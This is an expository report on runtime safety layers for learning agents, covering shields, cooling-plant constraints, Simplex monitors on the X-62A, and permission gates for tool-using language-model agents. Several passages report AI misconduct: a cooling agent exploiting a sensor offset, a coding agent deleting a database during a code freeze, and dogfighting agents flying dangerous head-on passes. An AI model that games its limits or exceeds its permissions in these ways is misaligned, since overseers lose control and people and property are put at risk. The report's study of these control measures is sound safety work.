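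A repair can also come too late. In the second example, a submarine in a video game uses one unit of oxygen per step, until the rate doubles when 48 units are left. The repairing shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every test episode, while the fixed shield never did. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step and can dive to 92, so 48 units are just enough to surface from any depth. If the rate had doubled with 20 units left instead, the fixed shield would have allowed the submarine to be at a depth of 72 at that point. Surfacing would then have taken 36 units, so no repair could have kept it from running out.

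The method also pauses the agent during a repair, which is harmless in a game but may cause harm in a flooding mine. It can monitor only assumptions that a finite record can refute. If a shield assumes that methane will eventually clear, no number of hours with methane proves the assumption false, so the program can only issue a warning.

### Learning the probabilities from data

Often the engineer knows what can happen but not how often. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of past records. Instead of a single estimate for each probability, they compute a range around it. The distance from the estimate to either end is

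$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the action appears in the records and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. The shield then calculates with the worst values in the ranges.

Suppose the robot has slipped in 10 of 100 recorded moves and $\delta$ is 0.001. Then $\eta$ is 0.195, and the true slip rate could be as high as 0.295. At that rate, driving east along the middle row has a risk of 0.19, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks it. After 10,000 moves with the same share of slips, the upper bound on the slip rate is 0.12 and the risk is 0.03, so the shield allows it. More data make the shield less strict without weakening its guarantee.

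Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine such ranges with a limit on the total risk. The agent starts with a *violation budget*, for instance 5 per cent, and every action divides what is left among the states that may follow. On the slippery floor, with a known slip rate of 0.1 and a budget of $y$, driving east along the middle row requires

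$$0.9\, v_{\text{middle}} + 0.1\, v_{\text{edge}} \le y$$

where $v_{\text{middle}}$ and $v_{\text{edge}}$ are the budgets for the next step. The edge row needs at least 0.110, since even the most careful policy has that much risk there. With a budget of 5 per cent, this leaves 4.3 per cent for the middle row after one successful move, then 3.6, 2.8 and 1.9. Driving east takes at least 2.1 per cent, so after four moves the robot has to turn north. (It could try a fifth some of the time, because the shield also permits random choices.) The total risk is 4.5 per cent. A shield that judged each step separately would have let the robot carry on.

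Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the shield permits stays within the budget, both during training and afterwards. In their experiments, the ranges had an overall confidence of 95 per cent. When data were scarce, shields built from single estimates often broke the safety limit, while the robust shields kept to it but earned less reward. With too few samples in one version of the game Pac-Man, no robust shield could meet the limit. The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, all from a simulator, whereas a real robot would have to collect many of them near hazards such as the lava.

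In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid collecting data separately. They train the agent behind a shield and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience so far. A strict shield blocks unfamiliar actions, so the agent never finds out that some of them are safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of steps and pick any action at random. The method reduces accidents during training but can't rule them out, because these random steps bypass the shield and the default way of estimating the ranges carries no statistical guarantee for a limited amount of data.

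They also tested how far ahead the shield has to look. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity task, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. Each cell gives the final policy's average reward and the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

| Look-ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
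|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57, 40.1% unsafe | 24.61, 47.1% unsafe |
| 75 steps | 9.57, 40.1% unsafe | 13.55, 6.9% unsafe |
| 100 steps | 5.12, 0% unsafe | 8.27, 4.0% unsafe |
| 200 steps | 5.12, 0% unsafe | 1.24, 1.5% unsafe |

At the crossroads, looking ahead 75 steps worked no better than looking ahead 6. The danger was probably too far down the road for the shield to detect at the start, and later the agent could no longer change roads. In the gravity task, each increase in safety reduced the reward. Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 30.35 but crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes, even though the training reward penalised crashing.

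In the gravity task, an agent whose shield had the exact probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, with 4.5 per cent of episodes unsafe. With the learned shield at the same look-ahead, the agent earned 8.27, with 4.0 per cent unsafe. Uncertainty about the environment therefore accounts for much of the reward lost with the learned shield.

Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. assume that the engineer already knows every transition that can occur. If the robot can slip sideways through a gap in the wall but the model lacks that transition, more data won't add it. The method of Hamel-De le Court et al. can find missing transitions, but only if the engineer knows a minimum probability for each one. All three groups also assume that the probabilities stay the same, so probability ranges from a dry summer may be wrong in a wet winter. Repairing the assumptions can deal with a new kind of event, but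 only after it has happened. None of these methods adds a missing danger to the safety rule.

### Dangers outside the rule

The safety rule is also independent of the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents this as an advantage because engineers can keep safety and performance separate. This independence also means that a shield, like any other limit, does not correct a misspecified objective. If the robot earns a point for every parcel it picks up, it can stay in the dry row and repeatedly pick up and put down the same parcel, and the shield will not block it.

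A shield against one danger can increase another, just as the energy-market planner's precaution against an empty pool probably let in more false energy.

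## Cooling two commercial buildings within operators' limits

A shield needs a model of the environment, and few large buildings have one that is accurate enough. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane had no such model when they let a reinforcement-learning agent run two cooling plants on alternate days for about three months each. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes how the agent learned from the plants' records, under limits that the operators supplied.

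### The forerunner in Google's data centres

Google first used neural networks to advise the staff who cool its data centres. Evans and Gao (2016) announced this system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. The operators found its recommendations too much effort to carry out by hand, and by 2018 a new version controlled the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the five-minute cycle of an AI system that controls data centre cooling. The software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions will affect energy use and temperature, and selects the action that uses the least energy within the safety limits. It drops any action whose effects it predicts with too much uncertainty. It then checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local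 control system checks the action again against its own limits.

Operators can switch the cooling from AI control to conventional rules at any time. The system also leaves AI control automatically if it breaks a safety limit, and the transfer is gradual to avoid sudden changes. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings. At launch, efficiency was 12 per cent better than before AI control, and nine months later it was about 30 per cent better.

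*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning because, based on public sources, it might only predict the results of actions and pick the best. The survey does count the two-building experiments, although Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to Google's. The safeguards work the same way whether or not the system uses reinforcement learning.

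### Two plants and twelve settings

A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a building. Its chillers move the heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers outside release it into the air. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which engineers call free cooling. One of the two plants served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

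A rule-based controller normally ran each plant. On its own days, the agent took over the controller's decisions every five minutes, using 50 sensor readings chosen from the 176 available. Its action had twelve parts, with these ranges at one of the plants:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers | 40–52 °F |
| Number of chillers running | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers running | 1–3 |
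| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100 °F |
| Water flow to the towers | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of pumps in the tower loop | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 pounds per square inch |
| Number of pumps in the chilled-water loop | 1–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F |

The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over the five minutes. It didn't include comfort, so an agent without other limits would have maximized its reward by switching off as much as it could. Everything else the operators wanted had to be set as constraints.

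### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

The agent had to respect two kinds of constraint:

$$l \le a_t \le h \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(s_t, \dots, s_{t+H}) \le u$$

One kind of constraint limits the action $a_t$. For example, the temperature setting of a chiller may be at most 42 °F. A program can check this before the action is taken, so the agent never has to propose a forbidden action. The other kind limits what the sensors will measure over the next $H$ steps. For example, the water supplied to the building may have to stay at or below 45 °F. The water temperature also depends on the weather, the people in the building and the condition of the equipment, so the agent can only predict whether it will stay within the limit.

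Power grids have the same problem. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) say in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that action bounds are straightforward to enforce, but that the main difficulty is keeping the resulting voltages and power flows within limits.

The two plants had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The operators could tolerate small violations of the sensor constraints, which would normally suggest a penalty in the reward, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them, such as how much energy a degree of overheating was worth. The researchers instead trained neural networks to predict each constrained reading and discarded actions predicted to break a limit, so the readings stay within limits only if the predictions are right.

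Early versions of the networks made almost no use of the agent's actions. The old controller had nearly always made the same choices, so a network could predict the results well from the weather and the cooling load alone. Such a network can't filter actions, because if it predicts the same water temperature whatever the agent does, the filter lets every action through or blocks them all.

The usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal that the networks responded poorly to actions, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests based on a few dozen known relationships. One test raised or lowered a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. To make the networks respond to actions, the team restricted each prediction to the most relevant inputs. They also trained only on data from days when the agent was in control,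 although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

The constraints also apply to sensor readings, which can be wrong. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply sensor to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the chiller's sensor was at fault. If the supply sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the agent would have learned the same setting and sent water at 47 °F into the building without a recorded violation.

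### One decision from start to finish

The agent had about a minute for each decision, which took six steps:

1. Fixed rules choose how many chillers to run.
2. A program generates up to 100,000 combinations of the other settings, all within the action constraints and mostly close to the current settings.
3. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
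4. The agent discards combinations that may break a limit on the readings.
5. It selects one of the rest, usually the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
6. The building's local control system checks the action, changes it if necessary, and sends it to the equipment.

The ten networks start from different random values and see the data in a different order, so they tend to disagree where data are scarce. The agent uses this disagreement as a safety margin. If $\mu$ is the average of their predictions for a reading and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, an action passes only if

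$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

The agent treats energy use with the same caution and adds the standard deviation to the prediction. Here is an example with invented figures and a limit of 45 °F:

| Action | Highest water temperature, $\mu + \sigma$ | Average power, $\mu + \sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 + 0.5 = 44.7 °F | 400 + 10 = 410 kW |
| B | 44.6 + 0.6 = 45.2 °F | 370 + 10 = 380 kW |
| C | 43.5 + 0.3 = 43.8 °F | 405 + 20 = 425 kW |

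The agent discards B, although its average prediction is within the limit, and selects A.

The agent explores in 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 a day. It subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted power instead of adding it, then picks at random from the actions that passed the filter, favouring lower scores. A now scores 390 kW and C scores 385 kW, so the agent is slightly more likely to pick C. Exploration is necessary for the agent to learn what unfamiliar settings do, but it also makes the agent sometimes prefer an action because the networks' predictions for it are uncertain.

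The margin of one standard deviation is fairly thin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with that spread, an action that only just passed the filter would still have a 16 per cent chance of breaking the limit. The networks can also agree and all be wrong, for instance because they learned from the same faulty sensor. And a search through 100,000 combinations may favour those whose risk the networks underestimate, as happened with the robot-movement checker at the start of this report.

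If no action passes, the old rule-based controller takes over the plant. It also takes over if a reading breaks its limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if Trane or the research team switches the agent off. After a manual switch-off, only Trane can turn AI control back on.

### Savings and violations

To compare the agent with the old controller, Luo and colleagues alternated them daily. They excluded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions still had an effect, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They then averaged the savings across conditions, weighting each condition by its share of the hours. For example, if the agent saved 15 per cent in mild conditions and 4 per cent in hot ones, and 60 per cent of the hours were mild, the overall saving would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.6 per cent.

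The agent saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Rawat assigns the smaller saving to the university and the larger to the mixed-use complex, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder, which supplied the chillers with colder water and so reduced the power they needed. The old controller kept this water at a fixed temperature.

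The agent saved more in cool weather and at low loads, since a plant near full capacity leaves little to optimise. Both trials took place between the hot and cool seasons, so the savings over a whole summer would probably be smaller. But engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the agent might save more at an average plant. At one site, the savings grew over time, possibly because of learning, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. The trials were too short to separate these causes.

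The agent kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the old controller had to take over or how often the local control system changed an action. It is therefore unclear how much the agent's safety record depended on these backups.

### What the operators had not said

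The facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their rules in advance. Some rules were also hard to state. For example, one temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

The team found mistakes in the list of constraints in two ways. Sometimes the agent produced no action because the constraints contradicted each other. The team also regularly compared the agent's decisions with those of the old controller, and several times found that the old controller had taken an action the agent would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The managers evidently accepted these actions, although their written limits ruled them out. Trane and the researchers resolved the contradictions and relaxed the limits, but left the objective unchanged.

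The team also used rules for some goals that could have gone into the reward. Chillers shouldn't switch on and off too often, so each had to wait two hours between changes. A penalty for each compressor start, as in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, would have let the agent switch whenever the energy savings outweighed the wear. The fixed wait rules out this trade-off, but it avoids having to estimate the cost of the wear. Another goal was to spread running time evenly among the chillers over several weeks. The agent couldn't plan that far ahead, so the team didn't let it choose the order in which chillers start.

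Every constraint change that Luo and colleagues describe in detail resolved a conflict or loosened a limit. This may be because overly strict limits are easier to notice than missing ones, since they leave the agent with no allowed action or stop it from doing what the old controller does. Suppose the clinic needs cool rooms by six in the morning but nobody has written this down. An agent that starts the chillers late saves energy and breaks no rule, so the mistake remains until someone at the clinic complains.

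### Later deployments

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. The agent sets only the target for airflow into the data centre, while temperature and humidity have their own control loops. Meta trained the agent in a physics-based simulator, partly to expose it to conditions missing from the records. At the pilot site, the agent cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and temperatures stayed within specification. By September 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

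Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent entirely on past records from a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, the agent cut the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21 per cent. The researchers observed no safety violations.

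They put the temperature limit $\rho$ into the reward, as a penalty on the temperature $T$ of the air supplied to the servers:

$$\text{penalty} = w \ln\left(1 + e^{\,T - \rho}\right)$$

where $w$ is a fixed weight. The penalty is $0.05w$ at three degrees below the limit, $0.69w$ at the limit and $3.05w$ at three degrees above it. The agent thus has a reason to keep its distance, but like any penalty, this one doesn't rule out crossing the limit.

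The savings figure also excludes the energy needed to chill the extra water used when the agent slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further. Zhan and colleagues expect this effect to be small. The two-building experiments count the energy of the chiller plant but not that of the fans inside the buildings, which may have to work harder when the water is warmer. The largest savings in China, 20 and 21 per cent, come from comparing autumn days with a day in May.

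*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a direct comparison between penalties and a runtime layer. A controller that first learned by imitation, and then had its actions corrected by a separate step, had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power. The review also notes that learned controllers remain sensitive to reward design and have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

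## Learned pilots in a test fighter aircraft

In the two cooling plants, the old rule-based controller took over when no action met the limits. Control engineers have a general design for this, called Simplex, in which a trusted controller is kept ready to replace an unproven one. The US Air Force has a similar arrangement in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that learned agents have flown since December 2022 with human pilots on board.

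### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running system. An unverified controller does the work, a simple fallback stands ready, and a monitor switches between them. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. The states in which it could do so form the *recoverable region* $R$. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $f(s,a)$, the monitor allows the actions

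$$A_{\text{ok}}(s) = \{\, a : f(s,a) \in R \,\}$$

and replaces any other with the fallback's action. Engineers only have to analyse what one simple controller can do, whereas a shield computes the safest possible response. This makes Simplex more cautious. If the fallback can only brake, the monitor blocks an action even where a swerve would still avoid the obstacle.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) apply the design to a small simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking as hard as possible. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.41 metres of free space: 0.2 metres in which to stop, 0.2 metres for the distance it must keep from any obstacle, and 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its distance sensors.

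Suppose the rover is heading at top speed for an obstacle 0.45 metres away, and the neural network that steers it outputs a command to keep going. After another 0.1-second step, the rover would be 0.37 metres from the obstacle. If it braked then, it would stop 0.17 metres away, which is too close. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback now, while the rover can still stop at a safe distance of 0.25 metres.

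### Returning control and retraining

In the original design, the unverified controller stays off until someone turns it back on, and nothing prevents it from repeating its mistake. Phan and colleagues change both of these things. Their monitor returns control when the rover has at least 0.81 metres of free space, which is the 0.41 metres it needs at top speed plus the distance it can travel in five steps. If the monitor returned control at 0.41 metres, the network might immediately trigger another switch.

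While the fallback controller drives, the network keeps proposing actions that the rover doesn't carry out. A program simulates what each proposal would have done and retrains the network on the result. An unrecoverable proposal scores −20,000 and reaching the target scores 10,000. Any other action loses points in proportion to the distance from the target. The network doesn't train on the fallback's own actions, because it might learn to imitate a safe but less capable controller.

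In 10,000 simulated runs, the monitor switched to the fallback in 456. The fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which gave one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points and ended a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable action.

| Retraining updates | Unrecoverable action | Out of time | Reached the target |
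|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't show how the network would do with obstacles in new places. Even with the familiar layout, it needed the monitor in 8 of 1,000 runs.

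The second case is a simulated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback is to turn the pump off. The pump can't take back insulin it has delivered, so the monitor has to act well before blood sugar falls too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs at first and in none after 61 updates.

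In both cases the monitor could predict the next state using the simulation's own equations, but a real aircraft is much harder to predict.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses the two-seat X-62A to test flight-control software. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's system of *safety trips* dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that these limits lie within what the aircraft can withstand, so the pilot has room to recover.

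The safety pilot can also disengage the agent at any time. The F-16's original flight computer keeps running alongside the experimental system, according to *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* (2022), a notice from Calspan, which supports the aircraft. The fallback is therefore a proven flight computer with a trained pilot at the controls. Engineers can't verify a pilot the way they can verify a rover's brakes, but a pilot can handle situations the rules don't cover.

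Mock dogfights needed further limits. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which supplied some of the agents, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet between aircraft. Breaching either of these "knock-it-off" criteria was grounds for stopping the engagement. The company doesn't explain whether software or the pilots enforced them. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* mentions code that defined the permitted flight envelope, helped avoid collisions and restricted weapons use.

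The two news outlets disagree about where the safety trips are. The War Zone describes them as part of the agents, while The Air Current describes them as a part of the aircraft that the AI upgrade left unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues support the second description. This matters because engineers might alter a limit inside an agent whenever they update it.

### Agents that broke the rules or needed correction

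In 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest between agents flying simulated F-16s. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat a human pilot 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, human pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on.

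The early simulated agents had not yet trained on such rules, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). If a near miss carries no penalty and a kill wins the fight, flying at the opponent is a good strategy, so the objective was misspecified for any flight with people on board.

Shield AI bought Heron in 2021 and trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning, in millions of simulated dogfights a day. EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also supplied agents for DARPA's flights. They probably used reinforcement learning too, since the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, described its agents in general as learning from rewards in simulation. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his description and adds that the developers introduced rules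 against overloading the airframe only before the real flights.

Learned pilots began flying the test fighter aircraft with 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that the agents fought simulated opponents and kept within the real airspace boundaries. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron said that there were no major problems, but that the flights differed in some ways from the simulations.

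Pilots on early test flights found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively when it was about to fire its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance, which the engineers built into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. A safety trip might have stopped a dangerous approach, but the agent would probably have tried it again in the next engagement. As in Neural Simplex, the lasting correction came from retraining, although here people decided what to change.

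### What the absence of takeovers shows

For two weeks in September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials declined to say who won. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force that the safety pilots never needed the switch that disengages the agent. According to a DARPA video quoted by The War Zone, there were also no violations of the training rules.

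If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. That is hardly enough time for a person to notice a mistake and correct it, so the pilots' switch was probably a weak safeguard in these passes.

DARPA's programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and Defense News reports that the pilots never had to take over. If each flight has a chance $p$ of needing a takeover, the chance of none in 21 flights is

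$$(1-p)^{21}$$

An agent that needs a takeover on one flight in ten has an 11 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without one, so such an agent could well have produced the same record. With 95 per cent confidence, the 21 flights rule out only takeover rates above 13 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such flights.

The calculation also assumes that the same agent flew every time, but the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, and the pilots switched between agents in the air. If the final version of an agent flew only three times, its record would rule out only rates above 63 per cent. Each flight included several engagements, which adds some evidence, but engagements on the same day with the same agent are likely to have similar results.

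The team also chose the scenarios and made them harder step by step. Before flying, Shield AI's agents were expected to win more than 90 per cent of simulated fights when attacking and to lose fewer than 10 per cent when defending. This is sensible test practice, but it means the record comes from flights the team had good reason to expect would go well. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the tests had not included real sensors or uncooperative opponents. The number of takeovers also depends partly on how much the pilots tolerate, as it does with test drivers in California.

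Kohler mentions only the pilots' switch, not the automatic safety trips. A trip hands the aircraft to the safety pilot, so the report that the pilots never took over suggests that there were no trips either. A published count of trips would show whether this is correct.

The flights' safety depended less on the agents than these figures might suggest. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test was considered low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying, and gave much of the credit to the safety trips. The trips also allowed the Air Force Research Laboratory's team to change an agent and fly it again within hours. Because the software changed so often, the record is weaker evidence about any one agent. Those frequent changes were possible only because the aircraft had a safety layer that didn't depend on the agent.

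### Testing a layer by attacking it

When an agent stays within the limits, the layer has little to do, so a flight without a takeover hardly tests it. In September 2024, the school tested another layer, called Guardrails, on the X-62A by asking human pilots to break the layer's limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this layer.

Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and computes $h$, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command $a$ with the backup command $\psi(s)$:

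$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,\psi(s), \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how late the backup takes effect. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the pilot rolls towards forbidden airspace at 40 degrees per second, and the backup commands 20 degrees per second the other way. With a margin of 2, $\lambda$ is 0.14 and the combined command is 32 degrees per second towards the airspace. With a margin of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.61 and the command falls to about 4 degrees per second. At a margin of zero, the backup has full control. Simplex would have left the pilot's command unchanged until it switched to the backup.

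Over five flights and 14 test points, pilots flew toward an altitude floor, a ceiling and the edge of a virtual fence, and pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed a limit of 4 g. The altitude and fence limits held. The aircraft exceeded 4 g by fractions of a g because Guardrails clips only the command, and the aircraft's actual response is more complicated than the modeled response. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

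The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model treats airspeed as outside Guardrails' control, and none of the limits covered it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

Guardrails supervised only people in these flights, though it can also supervise a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a related layer over a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A. The layer had to steer the aircraft away from another aircraft in its path.

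### Later flights

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat of the X-62 VISTA during a mock dogfight, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. By February 2026, the aircraft was also testing software for evading missiles, again with pilots who could disengage the software, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

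In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 training jet. It carried out 27 intercepts across eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. The company doesn't give the number of failed attempts or takeovers, so the success rate can't be calculated. It also doesn't state whether the agent was trained by reinforcement learning.

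A parallel test that month put another company's agent on the aircraft and tried enhanced rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler reports the test in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but does not say whether the agent ever tried to cross those limits.

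## Gates and audits for tool-using language-model agents

Most limits on the test aircraft were numbers, such as a minimum altitude or a maximum g-force. A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, in which it names a tool, such as "create a purchase order" or "delete a file", and supplies the details, such as an amount and a supplier. A runtime safety layer can still intercept each call before it runs, but few of its limits can be simple ranges.

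### From bounds to permissions and budgets

Clipping works for a heater because 3 kW is a weaker version of 4.2 kW, but tool calls rarely have a weaker version. If an agent tries to delete a protected file, there is no intermediate file to delete instead, and cutting a €62,000 payment to €50,000 leaves the supplier €12,000 short. Masking and replacement work better for tool calls. The layer can hide a tool from the agent, refuse a call, or hold it until a person decides. It can also keep a running total of payments, because a hundred payments of €900 could empty the account even if each is harmless on its own.

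Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, recommend principles from computer security. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, the safety layer should refuse anything that no rule allows, and every call should pass through that layer. Among other incidents, they cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze. The agent could not have deleted the database if it had been permitted to read it but not delete it, regardless of how its model was trained.

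*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) applies rules of this kind to agents on a developer's own computer. Each rule allows a call, denies it or asks the user. The default rules allow reading files in the project folder, deny access to login keys and ask before deleting database records. In 14 test calls, the layer made the intended decision 13 times, taking 0.2 milliseconds on average. In the other case, it denied a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because a rule against wiping the whole disk compared only the start of the file path. The mistake was on the safe side, but it shows that a rule that checks a command's text can misjudge its effect.

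### One purchase order through four checkpoints

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, sets out a fuller design, with a purchasing agent as the main example. Each rule has a fixed format, shown here for large orders:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) |
| Class | Escalation |
| Condition | The call creates an order of €50,000 or more |
| Checkpoint | Before the action |
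| Response | Hold for a manager; deny after 10 minutes |

A rule also has an *operating point*, the threshold at which it triggers, here €50,000. The company chose this figure, which is not in the law, so the source field records why the rule exists but not whether it is legally sufficient.

A rule's class determines what happens when it triggers. A *hard* rule forbids the action, a *soft* rule permits it with a declared penalty, and an *escalation* rule hands the decision to a person. Suppose the agent proposes ordering €62,000 worth of laptops from a supplier the company knows well.

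1. **The gate** checks the order before the purchasing system receives it. The amount is above €50,000, so the gate holds the order.
2. **The escalation router** sends it to a purchasing manager, who can approve, deny or change it. The gate checks a changed order again, so an order cut to €55,000 goes back to the manager for approval. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, the router denies it.
3. **The monitor** watches the call while it runs. Besanson's sample rules don't use it, but suppose the purchasing system adds delivery charges line by line. A monitor could stop the call when the total passes the approved €62,000.
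4. **The auditor** compares the state before and after. It can't undo the order, unlike the energy-market auditor, which revised actions before the market executed them. But it can slow down or stop the next one.

Here the auditor checks a soft rule on spending over the past 24 hours. The company's cap is €500,000, and the rule triggers at €475,000. If the laptops bring the total from €433,000 to €495,000, the agent has to wait before its next order. The sample rules set the wait in seconds at

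$$e^{\min(\text{overage}/50{,}000,\; 5)}$$

If the overage is measured from €475,000, it is €20,000 and the wait is 1.5 seconds. Even the longest possible wait is 148 seconds, which would hardly restrain an agent with a daily budget.

The purchasing system itself also refuses any supplier that hasn't passed an identity check or that appears on a sanctions list. Besanson considers this much safer than writing the rule into the model's instructions, which the model may misinterpret or fail to follow. Rules are stronger in the code that directs the agent than in its instructions, stronger still in the tool, and strongest outside the agent's software.

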